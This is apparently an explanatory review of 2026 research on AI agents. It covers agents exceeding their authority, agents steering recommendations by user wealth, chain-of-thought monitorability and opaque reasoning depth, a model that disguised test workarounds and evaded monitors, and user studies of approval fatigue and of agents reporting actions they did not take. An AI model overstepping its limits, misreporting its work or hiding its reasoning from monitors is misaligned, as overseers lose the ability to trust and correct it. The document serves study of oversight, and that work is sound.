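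These results are consistent with AuthorizationBench. Zhang and colleagues tested Sol, not Astra, and Sol often overstepped in both sets of tests. The limits also differ. An authorised target in a hacking exercise is fairly explicit, whereas many of the limits in AuthorizationBench are only implied, such as permission to read a forum but not post on it. A model could learn to respect explicit limits perfectly and still misjudge implied ones. Running Astra on AuthorizationBench would show whether its improvement extends to implied limits.

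OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) credits Astra's improvement partly to alignment work at several stages, from the choice of data in early training to the way it graded the model's behaviour later on. That fits the finding that extra reasoning by itself did little to improve the models in AuthorizationBench. Capable models seem to learn the limits more easily, but they still need to be trained on them.

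A developer that has just had a serious failure will work hard to prevent another like it, so the fall from 48% to zero on a test modelled on that failure is probably larger than the improvement elsewhere. Even 300 runs with no oversteps would be compatible with a true rate of about 1%. The improvement was smaller in a broader comparison, a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own work, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. Some of that reduction might reflect missed cases, since OpenAI also found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor. Missed cases are less of a concern in the test with the authorised target because it measures what the model did.

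Halving serious misbehaviour on everyday work is still a substantial gain. It supports the view that a more capable model can be much better aligned than its predecessor when its developer trains for alignment.

### When knowing the user makes things worse

An agent can do only what it is authorised to do and still serve its user badly. For example, an agent asked to recommend flights is allowed to recommend an expensive one, but it may have chosen that flight because of something in the user's inbox.

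In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) ran 325,000 experiments to see whether agents do this. They asked 13 models to recommend flights, health insurance or graduate programmes from a fixed list of 200 options. The users were 32 invented people, all named Alex, who differed in finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. The agents could look up these details or infer them from emails. Since the options and requests were the same for everyone, any systematic difference in the recommendations had to come from what the agent learned about the user.

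They measured the gap

Δ = E[p | wealthy] − E[p | poor],

where p is the average price of the options that the agent recommends. Eight of the 13 models systematically recommended more expensive options to wealthier users. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gap, $198 for a flight and $284 a month for insurance. For GPT-5.5 the gaps were $92 and $122.

Larger models were no better than smaller ones, and in several families they were worse. For flights, the gap grew with model size in three of the four families.

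| Family | Smallest model tested | Middle model | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | nano: $13 | mini: $74 | GPT-5: $107 |
| Claude | Haiku 4.5: $141 | Sonnet 5: $176 | Opus 4.8: $198 |
| Qwen3.5 | 2B: $14 | 9B: $138 | 35B: $141 |

The smallest Qwen model seems to have treated users alike partly through lack of ability, since it looked up the user's finances in only 30% of runs. GPT-5-nano did find the information but didn't use it in its recommendations. More capable models didn't always have larger gaps. For insurance, the largest Qwen model had a smaller gap than the middle one. Newer models sometimes had smaller gaps too. GPT-5.5's was slightly smaller than GPT-5's for flights, and Gemini 3 Flash's was smaller than Gemini 2.5 Flash's.

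Whether this steering hurts anyone depends on the request. A wealthy traveller who writes only "I have a meeting in Chicago" may well prefer a direct flight in a better seat, and an agent that guesses this correctly is doing what a good assistant would. Priyanshu and colleagues accept that their price gap does not measure welfare in such cases. But they point out that the effect was uneven. Flights recommended to wealthy users were $85 more expensive than those recommended to a user about whom the agent knew nothing, while flights recommended to poorer users were only $51 cheaper.

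A request for the cheapest option is a clearer test, because the answer should be the same for everyone. Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones. The models usually presented the more expensive flight without mentioning the trade-off, so a user who read only the recommendation would not have known that a cheaper flight existed.

But this failure varied widely across models. When the user asked for the cheapest flight, the gap was only $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Claude Opus 4.8, even though Opus had the largest gap overall. Much of what Opus did therefore looks like guessing at the user's taste, which it mostly stopped doing once the user stated a preference. The criticism that agents override their users' wishes applies strongly to Gemini 2.5 Flash but much less to the other two.

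The study has other limits. Its users were either clearly rich or clearly poor, which makes wealth easier to detect than it would be in most real inboxes. Each experiment also consisted of a single request, so the user could not object and ask again.

Withholding information from the agent narrowed the gap only if it was the right kind of information. When Priyanshu and colleagues blocked the users' financial details, the gap for flights nearly disappeared. When they blocked employment details instead, GPT-5.5's gap for insurance grew by 40%, possibly because the model relied more on the financial information that remained. Limiting the agent's access to email could also widen the gap. Claude Opus 4.8 had a gap of $248 for flights when it could open only two emails, and $59 when it could read the whole inbox. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same pattern, and when limited to two emails it nearly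 always opened the two about money.

Stating a maximum price in dollars worked better than asking for the "cheapest" option. With a stated maximum, the gap fell close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that some agents interpret "cheapest" relative to what the user seems able to afford comfortably, and a dollar limit leaves much less room for that.

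## Are more capable agents harder to read?

Developers' published reports suggest that the leading models of 2026 are harder to read than earlier ones. OpenAI reports this of GPT-6 Astra, which exceeded its authority far less than its predecessor did. Google DeepMind and Anthropic report milder concerns about their own models. Researchers disagree about the cause and about how long written reasoning will remain useful to supervisors.

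Most of these results concern monitorability, which is how well an observer can use a model's chain of thought to predict its relevant behaviour, such as cheating.

### Why capability could make reasoning less readable

A model has to write down intermediate results when a problem needs more computation than it can do before producing the next word. A stronger model can do more of the reasoning before each word, so it writes down less of it on a given task.

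Suppose an agent has to decide whether a traveller who lands at 22:30 will reach the hotel before reception closes at 23:00. A weak agent might write down the landing time, allow 40 minutes for passport control and a taxi, and conclude that the traveller will be late. A stronger one might write only "book the other hotel". Its decision may be just as good, but a reader can't tell whether it considered the taxi. Stronger agents also make fewer mistakes as they work, so they write fewer corrections.

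Stronger models are also better at following instructions, including instructions about how to word their reasoning. Davies and Bearman point out that this control doesn't make a chain of thought unfaithful. The model would still have to use that control to hide something while finishing the task. But readers of older models' reasoning could assume the models had little control over its wording, and that assumption is now weaker.

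Developers can also design a model to do more of its reasoning between the words it writes. Researchers have nicknamed reasoning that stays in a model's internal numbers and never becomes words "neuralese". In *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, Hashim (2026) explains that developers have a commercial reason to choose such a design, because it can get more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model. Shorter written reasoning and better control of wording may come with capability whether or not anyone wants them, but a developer can decide against a new architecture, which is one reason the architecture has caused most of the argument.

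### Opaque serial depth

Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computation that passes through no readable step. A model also does a huge amount of work in parallel, but extra parallel work doesn't help much when each step of a plan depends on the one before. For that kind of plan, the model needs a chain long enough to hold the whole plan.

If each pass through a layer counts as one step, a model with L layers that writes T words of reasoning can run a computation L × T steps long. But it writes a readable word after every L steps, so its opaque depth is L.

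A looped model runs the same L layers r times before it writes each word. If M is the whole stack of layers and x is the input, an ordinary model computes M(x) and a model with three loops computes M(M(M(x))). The number of parameters stays the same, but the opaque depth rises from L to rL. Some designs loop only part of the stack, so only that part counts r times.

A latent-reasoning model passes its hidden vectors directly from one position to the next. Because the vectors are not converted to words between positions, the opaque depth is L × T. Writing words alongside the vectors doesn't reduce this depth, because the vectors still pass directly between positions.

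| Design | Opaque depth | With L = 100, T = 2,000 and r = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | L | 100 layers |
| Looped model | rL | 400 layers |
| Latent-reasoning model | LT | 200,000 layers |

Looping multiplies a model's depth by a fixed number, no matter how long the task is. An agent running on a latent-reasoning model, however, could spend hours building a very long plan without writing any of it down.

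Layers are a rough unit, since developers can define them differently. Sheffield and colleagues, who refined an earlier proposal from Google DeepMind, count elementary operations that each combine two numbers into one. For a standard transformer, they estimate the depth as

D ≈ L(4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where d is the length of the model's hidden vectors, S is the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. The logarithms appear because most of the work in a layer is adding up long lists of numbers, and adding n numbers in pairs takes about log₂ n rounds. If d is 8,192 and S is about a million, each layer contributes 52 + 20 + 17 = 89 operations. The three models in the table would then have depths of 8,900, 35,600 and 17.8 million. A more careful count for Gemma3-1B, a small Google model with 26 layers, gives 1,954.

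The measure also needs a rule for what counts as readable. Sheffield and colleagues count output as readable only if the model first learned to produce it by imitating text or other media that people understand. The developer also must not have added new symbols or vectors to the output, or trained the model to use words as a code for something else. A chain of thought that turns into gibberish during ordinary training still counts as readable. They accept this because the rule lets a developer calculate the depth before training starts, while the design is still easy to change. Low depth therefore means only that a model has to write down its long reasoning, the first of the five conditions for reading a chain of thought. People may still be unable to understand what it writes.

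### How fast depth has grown

Depth has grown slowly in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Sheffield and colleagues found that it rose roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters a model uses for each word, so a model 16 times larger would be about twice as deep. If developers follow the usual advice on dividing computing power between a larger model and more training data, depth should rise with the eighth root of training compute. Compute for leading models has grown about fivefold a year, which would make depth grow by a factor of

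5^(1/8) ≈ 1.22

a year, doubling every three to four years.

No open model that reasons in text had a depth above 17,000. Sheffield and colleagues don't know the figures for closed models, but would be surprised if any exceeded twice that.

Two open models were unusually deep. Kimi-K3 uses a variant of attention that allows longer chains of hidden computation, which the researchers consider somewhat concerning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's high figure is mostly due to a flaw in the measure. Each of its layers repeats a small balancing calculation on 16 numbers, which adds many operations but couldn't hold any reasoning. Without those operations, its longest path would be 25% shorter.

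The large gains in reasoning over the past two years needed little extra depth, at least in open models. Developers got them largely by having models write more, which gave supervisors more to read. But running a model's layers twice would immediately add as much depth as three or four years of ordinary growth.

### What developers found in their 2026 models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". In the main tests, Astra did a task and a second model, the monitor, answered a question about what Astra had done. For example, the monitor might be asked whether Astra had cheated on an impossible coding task, or whether a patient's opinion had influenced Astra's answer to a medical question. The score depends on both the cases the monitor catches and the innocent ones it correctly clears, so a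 monitor can't score well by flagging everything.

Monitors that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most reasoning lengths, mainly because Astra wrote shorter chains that often left out the evidence the monitors needed. Astra also produced empty or nearly empty chains more often. At medium effort, it scored lower than Sol on almost every test.

The gap narrowed when Astra wrote more, but didn't always close. In the medical test, the patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, while its chain of thought gave reasons that seemed independent of that opinion. On the impossible coding tasks, Astra often described its workaround as normal code modularization, while Sol more plainly described its own as bypassing the constraint. OpenAI says Astra's wording isn't necessarily deliberate concealment, but is consistent with an increase in motivated reasoning.

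Monitors given only actions and final answers did better on Astra than on Sol. Some of that improvement was real, because Astra's final answers to the medical questions mentioned the patient's opinion more often. But monitors given both the reasoning and the actions generally did worse on Astra.

OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measured the abilities that could make a model harder to read.

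| Measure | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains of 750–1,250 tokens that obeyed an instruction about their wording (OpenAI) | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Chains that obeyed such an instruction (UK institute) | – | 48% | 93% |
| Time horizon for mathematics without written reasoning (UK institute) | – | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

A typical instruction in OpenAI's test was to alternate upper- and lower-case letters throughout the reasoning. In one example, the older models discussed this instruction and then failed to follow it, whereas Astra complied from the first word. In another, the instruction was to think about anything except the trivia question. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly. The question needed only recall, so this doesn't show that Astra can work through a hard problem while writing about something else. But a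 reader could not have learned from the chain of thought where the answer came from.

The time horizon in the last row is how long a person takes to solve problems that the model solves half the time without writing anything first. The UK institute warned that Astra's figure may be too high because some of the problems might have appeared in its training. It found Astra's reasoning generally understandable but more compressed than Sol's, with more unclear phrases. The institute did not test whether Astra evades monitors, but in OpenAI's adversarial tests, Astra was better at evading them than Sol.

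The institute also found that as many as 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing on some long simulated cybersecurity tasks. This problem affects ordinary users more directly, because most customers can see only the summaries and would have had large gaps in an already incomplete record.

Google DeepMind and Anthropic report smaller changes. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind calls monitoring Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging compared to past models", but describes its reasoning as legible, informative and free of spontaneous obfuscation. Google DeepMind found that Argon controls its wording no better than Gemini 3.1 Pro after adjusting for the length of the reasoning. Anthropic has raised concerns about its Mythos-class models, its most powerful, and found that Claude Mythos 5.1 has slightly more control over its wording than Claude Mythos Preview. In its audits, Anthropic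 also finds unfaithful reasoning in every recent model, though less in the more powerful ones.

These companies use different tests, so their results can't show which model is hardest to read. But the results do suggest that models don't get harder to read at a fixed rate as they become more capable. Argon, a new leading model, has no more control over its wording than an older one. Astra has far more control than Sol, which OpenAI still used as its main comparison when it released Astra.

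### The dispute over Astra's architecture

In early September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that Astra uses "recurrent depth", another name for looping. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who worked on the paper by Sheffield and colleagues, said that, if true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of the company's leading models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". GPT-4 came out in 2023 and couldn't get far on a hard problem without writing down its working. Hashim reasons that if Astra can go at most twice as deep as GPT-4 before each word, it probably still has to write down much of its working too. Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses loops, but OpenAI has not fully confirmed it.

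Greenblatt welcomed the figure but said OpenAI might be able to increase the depth later. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, an essay written the day after the report, explains why this is easier with a looped model. Extra layers make all of training slower and more expensive, and a developer can't simply add more afterwards. With a looped model, the developer could train mostly with a few loops and then run it with more, perhaps after a little further training. Huginn, a research model, can use 64 loops although its training rarely included that many.

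However, adding more loops may eventually stop being worthwhile. The essay includes Claude Fable's summary of the research, in which larger models use fewer loops. Huginn averaged 32 in training, a later model called Ouro used four, and Loopie, the largest in the summary, used two. None of these is close to the size of a leading commercial model, so we can't infer from them how many loops OpenAI would find useful.

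Another objection is that a factor of two is already a lot. The researcher Geoffrey Irving asked specialists in circuit complexity, the mathematical study of what computations of limited depth can do. They told him that a limit on depth gives real assurance only if it is very low. The essay also cites an experiment on open models in which 1.3 times as many layers doubled the length of task a model could do without writing. At that rate, twice as many layers would give

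2^(ln 2 / ln 1.3) ≈ 6.2

times the length. The UK institute found a ratio of about 8.6 between Astra and Sol. So extra depth could account for much of Astra's jump, if Astra is about twice as deep as Sol. But the 1.3 figure is uncertain, and repeating the same layers probably helps less than adding new ones. Sol's depth is also unknown. Sheffield and colleagues think it plausible that OpenAI's earlier models were no deeper than GPT-4, and that Astra is two or three times as deep as they were.

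A limit on loops per word may not limit the depth of the whole run. Models keep intermediate results from earlier words in a cache so that later words can draw on them. In an ordinary transformer, depth stays at L because information in the cache only moves up through the layers. Baert (2026), in *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, points out that some looped designs save memory by letting different loops share space in the cache. An early loop for one word can then read the result of a late loop for the previous word and continue the hidden chain, so depth would grow with the length of the run even if each word got only a few loops. There is no evidence that Astra works this way, and one commenter on the post said that OpenAI's statements would be close to lies if it did.

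Baert also gave models long strings of simple arithmetic to do without writing anything down. Astra managed about four times as many steps as Sol and seven times as many as GPT-4. When Baert changed the tasks to block shortcuts, Astra still led the other models by roughly a factor of three. The test was informal, but it makes Pachocki's figure less reassuring. If Astra is at most twice as deep as GPT-4, most of the improvement must come from something else, such as training that makes better use of each layer.

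OpenAI favours an explanation other than architecture. It found that Astra's control over its wording increased during reinforcement learning, when a model tries tasks and receives rewards. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the content of the chain of thought, and quite confident that architecture did not cause the increase in control. This doesn't rule out the possibility that the architecture helped Astra do more without writing. Raschka, who writes about how language models work, notes that looping doesn't by itself suppress written reasoning. It may let a model write less, but so would making an ordinary model larger.

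Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, tested looping directly. They gave small looped models questions with and without a suggested answer, and had a monitor judge whether the chain of thought credited the suggestion. If a model's success rate is p₀ without the suggestion and p₁ with it, then at least a share

R = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁

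of its successes are due to the suggestion. The monitorability score is the share of successes that the monitor attributes to the suggestion, divided by R and capped at 1. For example, if the suggestion raises success from 40% to 80%, R is one half, and a monitor that attributes only 30% of successes to it gives a score of 0.6.

When the prompt discouraged the smaller Ouro model from mentioning the suggestion, doubling the loops from four to eight cut its monitorability score on logic questions from 77.9% to 41.8%. Its scores also fell on science and engineering questions, but the other five kinds of task showed no similar decline. Looped models were not systematically harder to monitor than ordinary ones of similar size or depth. These results suggest that extra loops can make a model harder to monitor in some conditions, but that a looped design doesn't necessarily do so. The Ouro models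 have only 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and normally run with four loops, so they are a poor guide to a leading model designed to run more loops.

Many of the critics worried more about what other companies might do next than about Astra itself. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that OpenAI appeared to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". Kahn (2026) reports in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* that several experts feared the move would make looping normal and encourage rivals to take it further. This concern is reasonable even if looping contributed little to Astra's results. If a rival can train a looped model cheaply and then add loops whenever it needs better performance, competition will push it to do so.

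### Whether written reasoning was ever going to last

Pachocki himself called chain-of-thought monitoring "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction", for reasons that don't depend on architecture. *Astra is hard to monitor* is more pessimistic, arguing that such monitoring will probably never be easier than it is now, and that within a year it will very likely be unable to do the job OpenAI wants it to do. On this view, the dispute about loops is partly a distraction, because stronger models would have less and less need to write out their reasoning even if every developer kept its present architecture.

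The best argument against the view that more capable agents are harder to read is that they still have to write out their reasoning on hard tasks. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026), Google DeepMind's alignment team accepts that chains of thought are often unfaithful on easy tasks, but expects them to be informative on hard ones, where the model needs the chain to get the answer right. Many of the worst things a misaligned agent might do, such as carrying out a long sabotage plan, are hard enough that it would need to reason in writing.

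OpenAI's results for Astra support the argument. The company found no evidence that Astra can hide the reasoning a task requires by encoding it in ordinary-looking text. When Astra was given mathematics problems that it can solve only by writing out its working, a monitor with access to everything always detected the work. OpenAI concludes that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that don't need written reasoning.

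But the number of such tasks is growing. If the UK institute's estimates are right, Astra can solve problems that take a person ten or twenty minutes without writing out its reasoning, and Sol could not. Users can't rely for long on a limit that moves that far between two models. Agents are also taking on longer jobs, which should require more writing, so what matters is whether a harmful plan continues to require much more reasoning than a model can do without writing. The amount that an agent must do without writing may be smaller than researchers once thought. The essay on Astra's architecture uses the Hugging Face incident to argue that an agent doesn't need to work out a whole plan this way if it can first find a way to hide its later reasoning.

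### Proposals for disclosure

Outsiders can't settle the dispute about Astra because they don't know how it is built. Sheffield and colleagues want companies to publish the opaque serial depth of their models. To protect trade secrets, a company could give the figure as a multiple of the depth of a model whose design is public. Pachocki's statement took a similar form, but OpenAI has never published GPT-4's design, so outsiders can't convert "within a factor of two" into a number. Sheffield and colleagues also want companies to disclose when they train a shallow model on the output of a deep one, since the shallow model might learn habits it could not have developed on its own.

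A group of agents that exchanged hidden vectors could do a great deal of work out of sight even if its longest chain of computation were no longer than a single deep model's. Measuring depth alone would miss this work, so Sheffield and colleagues suggest also tracking the total computation in any set of models that communicate without readable text.

Davies and Bearman propose a broader set of disclosures, chosen from 21 candidates. Developers would give qualified outsiders access to raw chains of thought and the relevant facts about a model's architecture. They would also publish a legibility score from 0 to 4, the results of several kinds of faithfulness test, the share of harmful behaviour that escapes the monitor, and how much monitoring the chain of thought improves on monitoring actions alone. At least one leading developer already reports something on each of these, so the proposal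 seems practical. But developers use different tests, and outsiders can rarely repeat them.

One argument for disclosure is that a company may be reluctant to give up performance for readable reasoning unless it knows that its rivals are doing the same, and published figures would help it find out. They would also expose a company to criticism if its models became harder to read. Criticism does not always deter a company, though. OpenAI published the unfavourable results for Astra, drew heavy criticism, and released the model anyway. OpenAI says it will not accept a further decline in readability beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations, but it has not said what the limit is.

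Some of this information may reach a regulator before it reaches the public. In a 2025 paper, Pachocki and co-authors asked developers to evaluate and report how monitorable their models are. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that, under the European Union's code of practice, developers make this report to the EU's AI Office.

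## How well do people supervise agents whose reasoning they cannot see?

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation leaves people the work they are least practised for. The machine does the routine work, and the operator has to watch it and step in when something unusual goes wrong. But operators learned the job by doing the routine work, and without it their skill and their sense of what the system is doing fade. Someone who supervises an AI agent is in a similar position, and usually can't see the agent's reasoning. The user can judge only the actions the agent asks to take and the work it hands back. Experiments in 2026 suggest that people judge both rather badly, and often don't realise it.

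### Three ways of giving permission

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested how people without software backgrounds judge an agent's actions. The 113 participants each supervised the same simulated day, in which an assistant sorted out email and a calendar, arranged a ride to the airport and finished planning a trip. The assistant attempted 18 actions, 11 of which were necessary for the day's stated goals. The other seven went beyond those goals and included reading the user's bank transactions and announcing the trip in public.

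Each participant used one of three permission designs. In the first, they allowed or denied each action. In the second, a model let eight actions through and referred the other ten to the participant. In the third, participants began by setting standing rules for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never". Five actions outside these categories ran automatically.

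| | Approve each action | Model reviews first | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Permission requests per participant | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Requests to overreach that participants approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of each action and 14.5 points less than review by a model. The second difference was not reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

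The rules did little because most of them only postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreaching requests that came back to them. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under standing rules, participants had approved 133 when asked, and "allow" rules had let through the other 15. If these participants had approved requests at the same rate as the first group, their rules would have blocked about 61% of overreach, slightly more than requiring approval for each action did.

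It isn't clear why they approved so much more. This may be partly because the strictest people had already chosen "never", leaving more permissive people to answer the requests. That could matter for private information, where ten of the 35 chose "never", but it can't explain much about spending, where 31 chose "ask". Nineteen of those 31 approved $12 of travel insurance that nobody had requested. Even if the other four participants would all have refused it, the approval rate would be 54%, compared with 35% in the group that had to decide on each action. Perhaps setting a rule made people feel they had already been careful, but Yan did not test this.

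In the second design, the model referred all seven overreaching actions to the participants, but they approved nearly half of them.

Some of these approvals may have been sensible. Overreach here means going beyond the original request, and a traveller who sees an offer of cheap insurance may want it. Once the traveller agrees, the agent is authorized to buy it. Approvals that contradicted participants' own earlier answers are harder to excuse. Before the task, participants had said which actions an assistant should never take without being told to. Under standing rules, 56 requests matched one of these "never" answers, and participants approved 24 of them.

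The participants had no real money or data at stake, and might be stricter with their own accounts. Still, they refused far fewer out-of-scope requests than the simulated user in AuthorizationBench, which refused all of them. They also reported a strong sense of control in all three designs, including the one that protected them least.

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying attention to what they are approving. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that Anthropic and Perplexity both named approval fatigue as a core weakness in their responses to a US government consultation. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of its permission requests. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, since most of a coding agent's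 requests are probably harmless.

If attention runs out, asking about more actions can make supervision worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion with a model of a reviewer who tires. To see how it can happen, suppose an agent takes 100 actions in a day, ten of them harmful, and a filter ranks them by risk. The riskiest 20 include eight of the harmful actions, and the riskiest 50 include all ten. Suppose also that a reviewer who receives n requests catches each harmful one with probability

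p = e^(−n/50).

In an example with invented numbers, a reviewer who sees only the riskiest 20 of 100 requests catches about 5.4 harmful actions on average, one who sees 50 catches 3.7, and one who sees all 100 catches 1.4. The best number of requests to show depends on how quickly real people tire. In Yan's experiment, the group with the most requests also refused the most overreach, so 18 requests in one short session were evidently too few to cause much fatigue.

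For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents at work and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. One interviewee said that reviewing everything defeats the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". In the survey, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and 40.2% said they let agents run with little active monitoring. People tend to overstate their diligence in such surveys, so they may supervise agents less closely than these figures suggest.

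But they remain more careful about some actions than others. About three quarters said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data. This is a reasonable way to ration attention, but it protects only against actions that look dangerous. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and the agent also changed others, which its permissions allowed.

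The survey also suggests that showing users more of an agent's reasoning would have limited benefit. Current products display only part of that reasoning, yet 42.1% of respondents sometimes cut short or skip their review of it because of time, fatigue or the amount of text.

People who check other work carefully don't necessarily check agents' actions carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Developers who reviewed code carefully overall were no more careful about approving actions. A few specific habits did matter. For example, developers who checked edge cases were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review. Careful code review may not carry over in general because reviewers can read a code change but have to predict what a command will do.

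### Feeling careful and finding the fault

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, distinguish three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they checked the agent's work. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly did to check it, such as running tests or reading the code. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the fault.

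The researchers compared the three by giving 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks and a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a silent defect in two. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality.

In one task, the agent wrote code to calculate the balance on a member's account, but the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example did not necessarily reveal the error. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would have found it, because the code would have shown the full charge as the balance instead of zero.

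Participants missed the silent defect in 43 of 71 cases, although almost all of them had done some checking themselves. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. Average confidence was nearly the same whether they had caught the defect (4.30 in the first round) or missed it (4.12).

| How far participants got | Silent defects, out of 71 |
|---|---|
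| Checked something beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk that the task actually posed | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, for a total of 28. The largest drop was between checking something and checking the right thing. Many people reran an existing example or asked the agent to check its own code. They needed to know where the agent might have gone wrong, which interfaces that display an agent's unstated choices are meant to show. In five cases, the participant had the evidence but misread it.

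People had some sense of how hard they had looked. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught. They also spent longer on the tasks where they succeeded, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8. A user who feels less thorough than usual should probably take that seriously, but feeling confident is very weak evidence that they missed nothing.

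A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but not for long. When a silent defect came straight after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the contrast is suggestive at best. If it holds up, a reliable agent will be hard to supervise because people will rarely see it fail.

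Participants caught one defect 75% of the time and another 8% of the time, so the overall miss rate depends on which defects the researchers chose and is a poor guide to how often people miss mistakes in ordinary work. But the conditions were favourable in one respect, because participants could read all of the agent's code, which was a single function for each task. A user who delegates a larger job has much more to inspect.

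### What users report going wrong

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied failures that users had noticed. They collected 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and used a language model to find cases in which an agent had handled a delegated task in a way its user did not expect. They excluded cases where the agent lacked the ability to do the task, which left 6,623 failures in 23 categories.

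| Most frequent failures | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Keeps running without making progress | 15.4% |
| Ignores an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Departs from the agreed plan | 11.5% |
| Reports actions it did not take | 10.3% |
| Uses far more resources than the task warrants | 9.1% |
| Acts outside the scope of the task | 7.5% |

These are shares of complaints, not failure rates. Most of the posts came from forums about coding or running models at home, and people post about what annoys them. The researchers also showed written examples of the failures to 73 experienced users and asked which ones they had met. The ranking from Reddit had almost no correlation with what these users had experienced. When the researchers asked users to recall a failure before showing them any examples, only about half described a specific one. None mentioned excessive flattery or apology, yet 13 of the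 16 people who later read an example of it said they had experienced it.

The users also rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. The failures they considered most serious, such as bypassing a security control, were generally those they expected to be hardest to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). Only five of the 17 users had seen an agent bypass a security control, and four had seen one pass a check without doing what the user wanted. Such failures may be rare, or users may seldom notice them. User reports don't show which is true, so they are a poor basis for deciding that an agent is safe to leave unsupervised.

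### How long agents work unattended

Most stretches of unattended work are short. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. But the 99.9th-percentile stretch grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. *SWE-chat* (2026), an independent collection of real coding sessions, reports 55 minutes at the same percentile.

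Those figures predate the leading models of autumn 2026, and users have since handed over larger jobs. OpenAI reports that in May 2026, more than 70% of users gave its Codex agent a task that would take a person over an hour. Some people also run several agents at once. According to Daniel Vaughan (2026), OpenAI staff at the 99th percentile accumulated 71 hours of agent work a day in June, which is equivalent to about three agents running around the clock and far more than one person could watch. Such heavy use is far from typical, since 63.9% of individual users ran no agents in parallel.

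People oversee a smaller share of an agent's actions when the task is harder. On Anthropic's developer platform, 87% of actions in the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% in complex ones. This is partly because complex tasks take more steps, which makes it less practical for a person to approve each one. The figures may also miss some oversight, because Anthropic can't see every check its customers carry out.

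### Whether experience makes supervision better or worse

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and extend it. As users lose skill and attention, they rely more on quick cues, such as a fluent explanation or a passing test, and approve things they should have stopped. Developers may then treat those approvals as a sign of success and train on them. Agents would learn to present plans that are easy to approve, which would make careful checking even less likely.

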